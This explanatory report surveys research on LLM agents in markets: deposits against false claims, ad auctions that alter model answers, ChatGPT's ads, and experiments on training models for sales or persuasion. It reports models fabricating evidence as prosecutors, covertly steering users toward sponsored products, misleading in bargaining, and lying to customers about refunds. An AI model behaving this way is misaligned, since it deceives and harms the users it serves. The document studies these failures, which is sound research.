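A deposit can make a false claim expensive even for a seller that doesn't care about its reputation. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, using a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. A good item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A cheap item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. Only the seller knows before the sale whether an item is good or cheap.

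In one version of the market, buyers can rely only on each other's ratings. In the other, sellers can also back a claim with a deposit (8 dollars for a good item). A buyer can pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim, and receives the deposit if the claim was false.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| good item, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| cheap item, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
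| cheap item sold as good | $6 | −$4 |
| cheap item sold as good, with a deposit that the buyer wins | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller that has made a deposit expects to earn 6 − 8p from it. Honesty pays better when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

This comparison is per item, but a seller in the experiment had 18 dollars per round for production, enough for nine cheap items but only four good ones. If deposits did not use up that money, a seller would earn more by being honest only if buyers challenged more than about half of the false claims. A buyer has reason to challenge whenever it thinks the chance of fraud is above one in eight, because the possible reward is eight times the fee.

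Over ten rounds, the number of cheap items sold as good fell from about 46 with ratings alone to 14 with both ratings and deposits. The buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485, and sellers earned about a third more. Deposits also have an advantage near the end of a game, when a bad rating no longer matters. All the sellers in the market without deposits said, when asked, that they planned to exploit the last rounds.

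The comparison put ratings at a disadvantage, though, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so a bad rating never lost anyone a sale. A calculating seller could also have skipped the deposit and still sold its fakes. When the researchers told sellers they were in a price war, deposits made little difference, and sellers sold 8 fakes with deposits and 10 with ratings alone. There were only five runs of each kind, all with one old model. The results show that a deposit can work when buyers can prove what they received, but not how much it would add to ratings that affect sales.

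### Testing the product

Penalties and deposits take effect only after a customer discovers the lie, but a platform that can run the product can check it without waiting for a complaint. Tang and colleagues suggest that a tool store publish, next to each description, which facts the tool has returned. The contact database's seller could still claim that it supplies prices, but an agent would see that it never had. The experiment's 600 test runs cost $8.94 in total. Public records would also give good sellers a reason to point to their results, and make buyers suspicious of sellers who didn't.

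Such tests are cheap because it is easy to check whether a data tool returns a product's price. Testing how long a washing machine lasts takes much longer, and for many products somebody would have to pay a laboratory or an inspector to do the testing. Even a digital tool that has passed a test may later be changed by its vendor.

*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that buying agents pay for verified product data themselves, one fact at a time, until the next fact is worth less to them than it costs. An agent buying a 900-dollar washing machine might pay 50 cents for its repair record but not for a certified measurement of its colour. To choose well, the agent has to judge what a fact is worth before seeing it. The models in Wadi and Ma's experiment often failed to ask for a package's weight when information had a price and their goal was vague, so users of such agents would have to say quite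 precisely what they wanted.

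## Can influence over a model's answer be sold without spoiling the answer?

A seller that rewrites its product page to attract language models pays nothing to the companies that run them. Those companies could sell influence themselves and use the money to offer free assistants. Search engines do this by placing ads beside their results, but an assistant's answer is one continuous text with no obvious place for an ad. Several groups of researchers have therefore designed auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the text. Most of these auctions give bidders good reason to bid honestly, but the research has hardly measured what readers lose. ChatGPT, which has carried ads since February 2026, shows them below the answer instead.

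### The token auction

Dütting and colleagues consider a space for advertising that several advertisers could share. Each advertiser supplies a language model that would write its ideal ad, and a single number as its bid. The auction then produces the ad one token at a time:

1. Each advertiser's model reads the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The mechanism mixes these probabilities, with more weight for higher bids.
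3. It draws one token from the mix and adds it to the text.
4. It charges an advertiser if its bid changed the token in its favour.

The simplest way to mix the probabilities is the linear mix, an average weighted by the bids:

q(t) = [b₁p₁(t) + … + bₙpₙ(t)] / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t, bᵢ is the advertiser's bid, and q(t) is the probability of t in the mix. Suppose an airline called Alpha and a resort called Beta share an ad, and the next token must be one of their names. The airline's model gives "Alpha" 0.8 and "Beta" 0.2, while the resort's gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the airline bids 2 and the resort bids 1, the probability of "Alpha" is

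(2 · 0.8 + 1 · 0.2) / 3 = 0.6

and that of "Beta" is 0.4. The table shows what happens when the airline changes its bid and the resort still bids 1. The last column assumes that each appearance of "Alpha" is worth 2 to the airline.

| Airline's bid | Chance of "Alpha" | Chance of "Beta" | Airline's average payment | Airline's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
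| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 68% | 32% | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The payments follow a version of the second-price rule, in which a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. To apply it, the mechanism draws a random number r between 0 and 1. It chooses "Beta" if the probability of "Beta" is above r, and "Alpha" otherwise. Suppose r is 0.5. If the airline bids nothing, "Beta" has a probability of 0.8 and wins. As the airline's bid rises, this probability falls, and it reaches 0.5 when the bid is 1. Any bid of 1 or more therefore produces "Alpha", and the airline pays 1, whether it bid 2 or 200. If r is 0.9, "Alpha" appears even without a bid from the airline, so the airline pays nothing. Averaged over all values of r, a bid of b costs

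∫₀ᵇ [q(b) − q(x)] dx

where q(x) is the probability of "Alpha" when the airline bids x. As the table shows, an airline that values the word at 2 does best to bid 2.

### Why the mix must be monotone

A price of this kind exists only if a higher bid never makes the mix worse for the bidder, a condition Dütting and colleagues call monotonicity. They define "better" and "worse" for an advertiser that cannot put a value on either of two mixes. One mix is better than another if, for every token, its probability is at least as close to the one in the advertiser's own model, and on the same side of it as the other mix's probability. An advertiser whose model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 thus prefers a mix of 0.7 and 0.3 to one of 0.8 and 0.2. The definition does not rank 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5, because they are on opposite sides of the advertiser's probabilities.

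If the mix is monotone, raising a bid never lowers the probability of a token the advertiser wants more of. For any given random number, the result then switches to such a token at no more than one bid, and that bid is the price. Without monotonicity, the result could switch back at a higher bid, so no single bid would separate winning from losing.

The linear mix meets the condition. The log-linear mix, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities, does not:

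ln q(t) = [b₁ ln p₁(t) + … + bₙ ln pₙ(t)] / (b₁ + … + bₙ) − C

C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the airline example this mix gives 0.61 and 0.39, almost the same as before. With three tokens, though, an advertiser's bid can move a token's probability away from what the advertiser wants. Suppose one advertiser's model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other's gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both advertisers want the first token to appear half the time, but if they bid the same amount, it appears 56% of the time. If the first advertiser had bid nothing, it would have appeared 50% of the time.

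The log-linear mix still has the advantage of matching what RLHF would produce if a developer trained one model on all the advertisers' rewards, weighted by their bids. The linear mix matches what a model would learn from the advertisers' pooled texts, also weighted by their bids.

Dütting and colleagues tried both mixes on a version of Google's Bard. With the linear mix, the ad named both the airline and the resort when the airline's share of the bids was between 40 and 75%. With the log-linear mix, it did so only at 45 and 50%. Some ads offered things neither advertiser had mentioned, such as a free fourth night. When two competing hotels shared the ad and bid similar amounts, the linear mix combined their names into "Gamma Resort" and "Beta Hotel", neither of which existed. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the payment rule doesn't prevent them.

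The auction also relies on advertisers to submit honest models. Dütting and colleagues think that an advertiser could hardly gain by altering its model, because nobody can foresee how changing one token's probability will affect the whole text. In the small example, however, the airline gains by exaggerating. If it submits a model that always chooses "Alpha", a bid of 2 raises the probability of "Alpha" to 0.73 at an average cost of 0.35. With its honest model, it would have to bid 8 and pay 0.79 for the same result.

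### Selling a place in what the model reads

The token auction produces only the ad, but users mostly want an answer to a question. Many assistants first look up relevant documents and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, propose to look up ads in the same way. For each segment of the answer, such as a sentence, an auction selects an ad, and the model writes the segment so that it mentions the ad. Ad i wins with probability

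qᵢbᵢ / (q₁b₁ + … + qₙbₙ)

where bᵢ is the bid per click and qᵢ measures how relevant the ad is to the question. The auction multiplies each qᵢbᵢ by a random factor and picks the highest result. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random factors, so a truthful bid is best.

In an experiment, a user asked for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four invented companies competed for places in a three-sentence answer.

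| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven | 3 | 0.87 | 54% |
| Velora | 3 | 0.36 | 22% |
| MassMart | 2 | 0.31 | 13% |
| EspressoEdge | 2 | 0.26 | 11% |

Hajiaghayi and colleagues compared two ways of placing three different ads. Selling all three places at once and letting the model decide where to mention the ads brought in 29% less money than selling one place in each sentence. But the answer was slightly closer to the one the model gave without ads, scoring 0.715 rather than 0.702 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

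Requiring an ad in every sentence makes the answer worse for the user. One sample answer recommends a novel for the "complex social issues that users of BrainChips technology tackle every day". The similarity score captures such damage poorly. The version with the lowest score, 0.67, only added the advertisers' texts at the end, where a reader could easily skip them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) objects more generally that an answer's closeness to an ad-free one does not measure what a person gains from it.

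Bidders cannot gain by misstating what a click is worth to them, as long as the relevance scores are proportional to the chance of a click. In the experiment, however, the scores came from a program that compares the meaning of texts, so an advertiser could raise its score by rewriting its text to resemble common questions. If Velora doubled its score, its chance of winning would rise from 22% to 37%, and its average price per click would fall from 1.37 to 1.27. A platform could prevent this by correcting the scores with data on actual clicks, but advertisers would then have a reason to write whatever attracts clicks.

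### Selling a position in the answer

An ad for dog food fits better after a sentence on feeding than after one on vaccinations. *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a separate click probability for each ad in each position. The platform then looks for the placement with the highest total value, where each ad contributes its advertiser's value per click multiplied by its click probability. In the version that maximizes this total, each advertiser pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and the second-price auction is its simplest case.

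Suppose someone asks how to care for a dog, and the answer has one paragraph on food and one on visits to the vet. A food brand earns $1 from a click and has a 20% chance of getting one. A pet insurer, whose ad goes with the paragraph on vets, earns $2 and has a 10% chance. Readers go through the answer in order and stop at the first ad they click. The expected value of each order is

insurer first: 0.10 · 2 + 0.90 · 0.20 · 1 = 0.38

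food brand first: 0.20 · 1 + 0.80 · 0.10 · 2 = 0.36

The platform puts the insurer first. This lowers the food brand's expected earnings from 20 to 18 cents, so the insurer pays 2 cents per answer, or 20 cents per click. The food brand doesn't lower the insurer's expected earnings, so it pays nothing.

In this design, the platform may rearrange the answer to suit the ads. Balseiro and colleagues prove that once each ad has its paragraph, the most valuable order ranks the paragraphs by how much each advertiser values a click, from highest to lowest. The paragraph on vets would therefore come first even if the dog's owner mainly needed advice on food. The total value includes only the gains of advertisers and the platform, so it leaves out any loss to the reader. If readers look at all the ads before they choose one, the order doesn't affect clicks, and the platform can leave it alone.

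Bidding truthfully is an advertiser's best strategy, or very nearly so, in all versions of this auction. But the theory assumes that the click probabilities are known. As in the retrieval auction, an advertiser could win more often by writing an ad that people click and then regret clicking.

### Selling a change inside the network

Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, change the calculations by which the model chooses its words, whereas Balseiro and colleagues' ads are separate pieces of text. A neuron is a small unit inside the network whose activity depends on the text. For each brand, the researchers look for neurons that make the brand's name more likely but have little effect on competitors' names. They double the chosen neurons' activity while the model writes. The platform sells the number of neurons that it amplifies.

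In tests on three small open models with 100 pairs of brands, amplifying more of a brand's neurons made the model mention that brand more often and affected the other brand in the pair much less. Multiplying the neurons' activations by 1.5 or less had little effect. Multiplying them by three often made the model repeat the brand's name over and over, which raised the number of mentions but ruined the answer.

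The platform offers each advertiser a menu of options at different prices. In one example, a user who has seen news of a humanitarian crisis asks where to donate. The Red Cross gets a brief mention for free. For 0.372, the platform amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer describes the organization in more detail and links to its website. For 0.419, it amplifies 700 neurons, and the Red Cross appears much earlier in the answer. Each advertiser picks the option that suits it best, and it cannot lower its prices by understating what the options are worth to it, because those prices depend only on the other advertisers' bids.

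Yun and colleagues are unusual in including the user in the platform's goal. They train a program to set prices that maximize

revenue + w · quality of the answer

where w determines how much the user counts. Raising w improved the quality of the answers and reduced revenue. With some brands revenue fell to zero, while with others the platform could have both good answers and substantial revenue. The quality score came from another language model, which rated how relevant and coherent the answers were. A fluent recommendation of an inferior charity could score well on both.

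The user also can no longer recognize an ad. The donor in the example would see an ordinary list of organizations, with no sentence that the platform could label as sponsored. Bidders can still try to lower each other's prices by all bidding less, as they can in a second-price auction.

### Ads below the answer in ChatGPT

Microsoft was testing ads in Bing's AI answers in 2023 and Perplexity introduced them in 2024, according to Balseiro and colleagues. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, its advertising was earning money at a rate of a billion dollars a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) gave ChatGPT's audience as 1.2 billion people a week. These figures work out to less than a dollar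 a year per weekly user, although many users see no ads.

OpenAI's user FAQ, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that ads can appear on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan, but not on more expensive plans or for anyone OpenAI identifies as under 18. A labelled ad appears below the answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image. Ads are not meant to appear near chats about health or politics. Users of the free plan can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

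Companies buy these ads in a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. In such an auction, the platform usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score. Suppose a luggage brand bids $5 per click and a hiking shop bids $3, but the shop's ad is twice as relevant to the conversation. The shop wins with a weighted bid of 6 against 5, and pays $2.50 per click, the bid that would have tied. OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also write "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their ad would be relevant. A company that pays only for clicks has some reason to list too many conversations, but the hints only guide ad selection and don't guarantee it.

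*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model reads the conversation and runs the ad auctions, so the conversation influences the choice of ad. OpenAI promises that ads do not affect the chat model's answers, because ads run on separate systems and advertisers cannot change or rank them. The chat model cannot see an ad unless the user shares it. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not the chats.

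If OpenAI keeps this promise, ChatGPT avoids the damage that the other designs do to the text. An outsider could test part of it by asking the same model the same questions many times from accounts with and without ads, then checking whether advertisers' products come up more often in the accounts with ads. This would not reveal a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, a critique from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to earn advertising revenue. It doesn't show that OpenAI has done this, but separating the ad system from the model would not rule it out, because a model that never saw an ad could still create more opportunities for ads by steering conversations toward shopping. OpenAI states that it does not optimize for time spent and puts users' trust before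 revenue, but outsiders would need information about the model's training to check this.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which go beyond a notice below the answer. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The agent does not alter ChatGPT's own answers, so OpenAI can keep its promise that ads won't influence them while the user takes advice from a model that acts for the seller.

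### What people choose when the model works for a sponsor

Experiments suggest that a conversation of this kind is far more effective than an ad beside a list. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a large catalogue. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

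The table shows the percentage of people who chose a sponsored book, which would be about 20% if sponsorship had no effect. The last column measures how well people could tell which books the system had promoted. It is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
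|---|---|---|
| search page, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 27% | 4% |
| chat, model told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

Placement alone had little effect, even in a chat. The large increase came when the model argued for the sponsored books, and it was similar for all five models. Labels and an advance warning lowered the figure by less than six points, a drop that could be due to chance. A model that had to hide its intention persuaded fewer people, but hardly anyone caught it. Most people missed the persuasion because they noticed no bias. In the openly persuasive chat, 22% did notice bias, and four in five of the books they named were sponsored.

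ChatGPT's current ads most resemble the experiment's placement conditions, but they are even more separate from the model's answers. In the experiment, the model showed sponsored books among its own recommendations. Sponsored Agents are more like the labelled persuader. Their users know whom the agent works for, but in the experiment that knowledge protected few people.

It is less clear whether the persuaded readers were worse off. After choosing, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real interest in the books. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the test could miss a loss in value when the book was worth less than a dollar to them anyway. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who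 kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by one point, which was not statistically significant, among those who had used the search page. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random, so the promoted books were no worse on average than the others. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because its product is expensive or would not sell on its merits.

Addison Wu and four colleagues tested 23 models in a case where the sponsored option was clearly worse for the user. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the experiments on twelve models. In the repeated experiments, the bias toward the sponsored option disappeared in every model when the user added a request of about thirty tokens for a table. Presumably, the expensive flight is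 hard to recommend when a table shows the cheaper one next to it.

Harmful products were the exception. Asking for a table did not solve the problem there, because users who don't know that a product is dangerous won't learn it from a row of prices. Users also have to know to ask, and few of Salvi and colleagues' participants suspected anything. A shopper who lets an agent choose and pay may never see a comparison unless the agent has standing instructions to make one and an unsponsored model checks the result.

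## Does training on market success make models less honest?

In the e-book experiment, models argued for sponsored books because the researchers had told them to persuade. A company could get the same result without that instruction by training a model to say whatever sells. Critics of market training expect this to make models less honest. In early tests on small open models, honesty usually declined, though one attempt to train a model to lie more had little effect.

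### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, speeches for real US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each text was based on a source, such as a product description or a candidate's biography, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to it. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

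GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, some from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model in training wrote two pitches, and each character wrote its thoughts about them and picked one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the pitch that lost the vote and trained the model on the winner by minimizing

L₁ = −average of log π(m | a)

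Here a is the product description, m is the winning pitch together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model gives to m after reading a. Lowering L₁ makes winning pitches more probable. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the characters' thoughts:

L₂ = L₁ − λ · average of [log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

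where m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, t₁ to t₂₀ are the thoughts, and λ, the weight of this part, is 1. A written thought can reveal which part of a pitch worked, while a vote cannot. Neither formula has a term for whether a pitch is true, so a false claim that wins votes becomes more probable just as a true one does.

One pitch was for a sports watch case whose product description didn't mention silicone. The original model didn't mention the material, the version trained with rejection fine-tuning praised "high-quality materials", and the version trained with text feedback described "soft and flexible silicone".

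### The headline figures and the results behind them

The paper's abstract pairs each gain in success with a rise in harmful behaviour, but the two are measured differently. The 6.3% gain in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original model, where 50% would be a tie. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is relative to an initial rate of about 2%. In two of the three pairs, the gain and the harm also come from different models or training methods.

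| Headline | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm for the model and method with the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales +6.3%, deceptive marketing +14.0% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | +5.7% |
| votes +4.9%, disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +26.2% and +8.5% |
| engagement +7.5%, disinformation +188.6%, harmful encouragement +16.3% | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | the same |

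At least one mismatch understates the harm, since the published figure for election disinformation is lower than the matching one. The absolute rates matter more, and the next table gives them as the percentage of texts GPT-4o flagged for each behaviour. Where there are two figures after training, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
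|---|---|---|---|---|
| misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43, 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41, 2.60 |
| populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01, 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45, 24.97 |
| disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97, 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41, 6.41 |
| harmful encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69, 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24, 1.37 |
| disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97, 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64, 5.53 |

The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, was from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Chance could easily produce that difference. The same model won only 50.08% of its sales contests, so it gained practically nothing. On a rough calculation that treats the texts as independent, only Qwen's increase in disinformation on social media is clearly too large to be due to chance, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

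The changes in the table vary in size, but 18 of the 20 are increases. Many share a starting model, so they are not independent. El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 18%, and so did populism, by an average of 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, harmful encouragement fell slightly, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of four cases.

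"Disinformation" here means any number that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article gave at least 78. This would include a correct figure that the tested model remembered from elsewhere, and would miss a false claim without a number.

### What human readers preferred

El and Zou tested one of the trained models, Llama with text feedback, on people. They showed 49 pairs of pitches to 38 participants, who chose the description that would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's choices well. The paper calculates that chance alone would produce such a preference less than one time in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the calculation treats all 925 choices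 as independent, when each person made about two dozen of them and each pair received about 19.

The test confirms that training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that dishonesty was the reason. At the 2.6% rate in the table, only about one of the 49 pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. In the simulation, training raised Llama's share of wins by 5.9 points and its rate of misrepresentation by 0.3 points, so even if every additional false pitch had won, most of the gain would have come from something else. A company that discarded the flagged pitches would therefore lose few sales.

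This reasoning depends on GPT-4o catching most of the dishonesty. When people checked 20 sales pitches, they found two deceptive ones that it had missed, and milder exaggeration such as "high-quality materials" can sway customers without being plainly false. Even so, these results are weak evidence that companies gain sales by sacrificing honesty. They fit better with the explanation that the model learned to write more appealingly and became slightly less accurate as a side effect.

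### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

A much larger effect appeared when researchers used reinforcement learning and rewarded persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models act as prosecutors in cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case comes with background information and a list of evidence, so a witness or document that appears in neither is easy to identify as made up.

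The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had three rounds to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model, that the defendant was guilty. The juror reported a probability of guilt after each round, and the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for using the required format. A "stubborn" juror started at 0.1 and a neutral one at 0.5. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

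After 100 training steps, both models moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, almost the maximum of 0.9. Before training, the smaller model moved the juror by 0.49 and the larger one by 0.37. Fabricated claims rose with training from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, for example, a trained model cited a made-up surveillance video from the pub. The smaller model made up evidence in 73% of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one. Fabrication also increased in two tasks the models weren't trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition.

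To find out what the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 ways of persuading, 31 of which they considered acceptable. Some cases are easier to win than others, and so are some set-ups, meaning combinations of model and instructions. The researchers therefore removed both influences before correlating each strategy with the result:

rₖ = correlation of (xₖ − aₖ − bₖ) with (y − a − b)

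Here xₖ is 1 if the prosecutor used strategy k and 0 otherwise, and y is the juror's final probability of guilt. The a terms are the effects of the set-up, and the b terms are the effects of the case. Three of the strongest correlations were for distorting real evidence, inventing evidence and "belief coercion" (dictating what the juror should conclude). But logical argument and anchoring (opening with a point that frames the rest) also correlated with larger shifts. The reward favoured any strategy that worked, whether honest or dishonest, and the models learned that lying worked.

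Lying was unusually well rewarded in this experiment because the juror couldn't check the prosecutor's claims. It never saw the list of evidence, its instructions said that the evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", and there was no defence lawyer to ask to see the video. The experiment is therefore a good test of what a model learns when nobody can catch it lying, but a poor guide to how often a model would lie to customers who read reviews and return goods.

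### Lies and errors

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish lies from other false statements by collecting fabricated claims from three stages of training and asking the models whether each claim was true. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it was still playing the prosecutor when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

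Wei and colleagues counted an unsupported claim as a sign of deception if the model could recognize it as unsupported, and as a sign of error if it could not. Any given version of the model found fabrications from later in training easier to spot, so the fabrications were becoming more blatant. But the models also became worse at spotting fabrications as training went on, and they made more mistakes while playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. The researchers conclude that both deception and error were involved.

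The prosecutor's answers are hard to interpret, because a model that insists on a false claim in front of the judge may be keeping up its lie. The direct question avoids this problem but still measures only what the model can work out later, which may differ from what it considered while writing. A customer who buys because of a false claim loses money whether the model lied or was mistaken. The difference matters mainly for the remedy, since a model that makes honest mistakes might improve if it learns to recognize them.

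Wei and colleagues tried to reduce dishonest and coercive strategies by training models to detect fabricated evidence. The models became nearly perfect at detecting it but used about as many of these strategies as before. Some even listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their reasoning and then used them.

### Instructions, examples and penalties

Before reinforcement learning began, the models used 6% and 14% fewer forbidden strategies when the instructions defined every acceptable and forbidden one. Training them first on 614 honest games reduced their use of forbidden strategies more, by up to 45% when GPT-5.4-mini had supplied the examples. Most of this improvement disappeared once the models trained on the juror's verdict alone.

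Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 for each of 11 forbidden strategies that appeared in a game. A prosecutor that moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 using two of these strategies would earn 0.26, less than an honest prosecutor that moved the juror by 0.40. The table shows how the models changed over 200 steps of training with this penalty. The first figure is for the 4-billion-parameter model and the second is for the 8-billion-parameter model.

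| Start of training | Forbidden strategies per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| detailed rules | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| detailed rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The penalty limited how much more persuasive the models became. Without it, and starting from the simpler instructions, the shift had grown by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. A company that adds the penalty will have a less persuasive model than a competitor that doesn't, and El and Zou expect this to cause a race to the bottom.

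The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced falsehood, possibly because it counted each strategy only once per game. The first invented witness drew a penalty of 0.3, but a second and third added nothing, so the penalty didn't discourage a prosecutor that had already lied from lying again. Penalizing each false claim might work better, but it would require counting them reliably. The model that played the juror also identified the forbidden strategies, and a prosecutor could in principle learn to hide them from it. A human check was somewhat reassuring: people agreed with the model 95% of the time across 30 games, in which half of the model versions had been trained with the penalty.

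### Training agents to bargain

Bargaining agents can check very little of what the other side tells them. *Used Car Salesbots?* trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, with its share of the gains from trade as the reward. If the seller would accept $1 and the buyer would pay up to $2, a price of $1.70 gives the seller a reward of 0.7 and the buyer 0.3. Without a deal, both get 0. The trained agent bargained against an untrained copy of the model. The trained agent knew both sides' limits, while the copy knew only its own limit and a range containing the trained agent's limit. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helpful candour even against the agent's own interest.

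The researchers used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how much a single training step can change the model. A price change of 0.10 in the table is a tenth of the gap between the two limits.

| Trained side | Method | Change in price | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
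| seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

If the seller's limit were $1 and the buyer's were $2, the seller from CISPO training would have sold at an average of about $2.03. The untrained buyer was paying more than the product was worth to it, which a competent agent would refuse to do. This seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower. Training one model to play both sides against itself did not lead to a fair split either. In one setting, the two sides' combined share of the possible gains fell from 90% before training to 83% after, because more negotiations failed.

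The researchers also ran the negotiations without messages, so the agents could exchange only offers. The trained buyer's price advantage almost vanished, which suggests that it had come from the buyer's messages. The trained seller still got high prices, but it made a deal in only 2.5% of negotiations, down from 63%. The test does not separate the effect of misleading messages from that of other persuasive ones. Still, honesty fell at every price level, from a few dollars to thousands, and the fall also appeared when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 rated honesty instead of GPT-5.2.

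### When training hardly changed the lies

The best contrary evidence comes from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduces a test called KnownLieBench. In the test, a model works in customer service for a company that would rather not give customers what they are owed. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund on her card, but the company wants her to take store credit. The model first has to answer a neutral question about what the policy requires. The test counts only cases where the model answers correctly, so a later denial is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

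The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B in both directions. The table shows how often it lied to customers who were owed something, when its instructions included the company's incentive. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true change.

| Training | Lies before | Lies after | Range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning for the company's preferred outcome | 51% | 53% | −6 to +10 points |
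| reinforcement learning for the outcome owed | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
| imitating dialogues with the company's preferred outcome | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 |
| imitating dialogues with the outcome owed | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |
| choosing between dialogues, with lies preferred | 47% | 55% | −1 to +15 |

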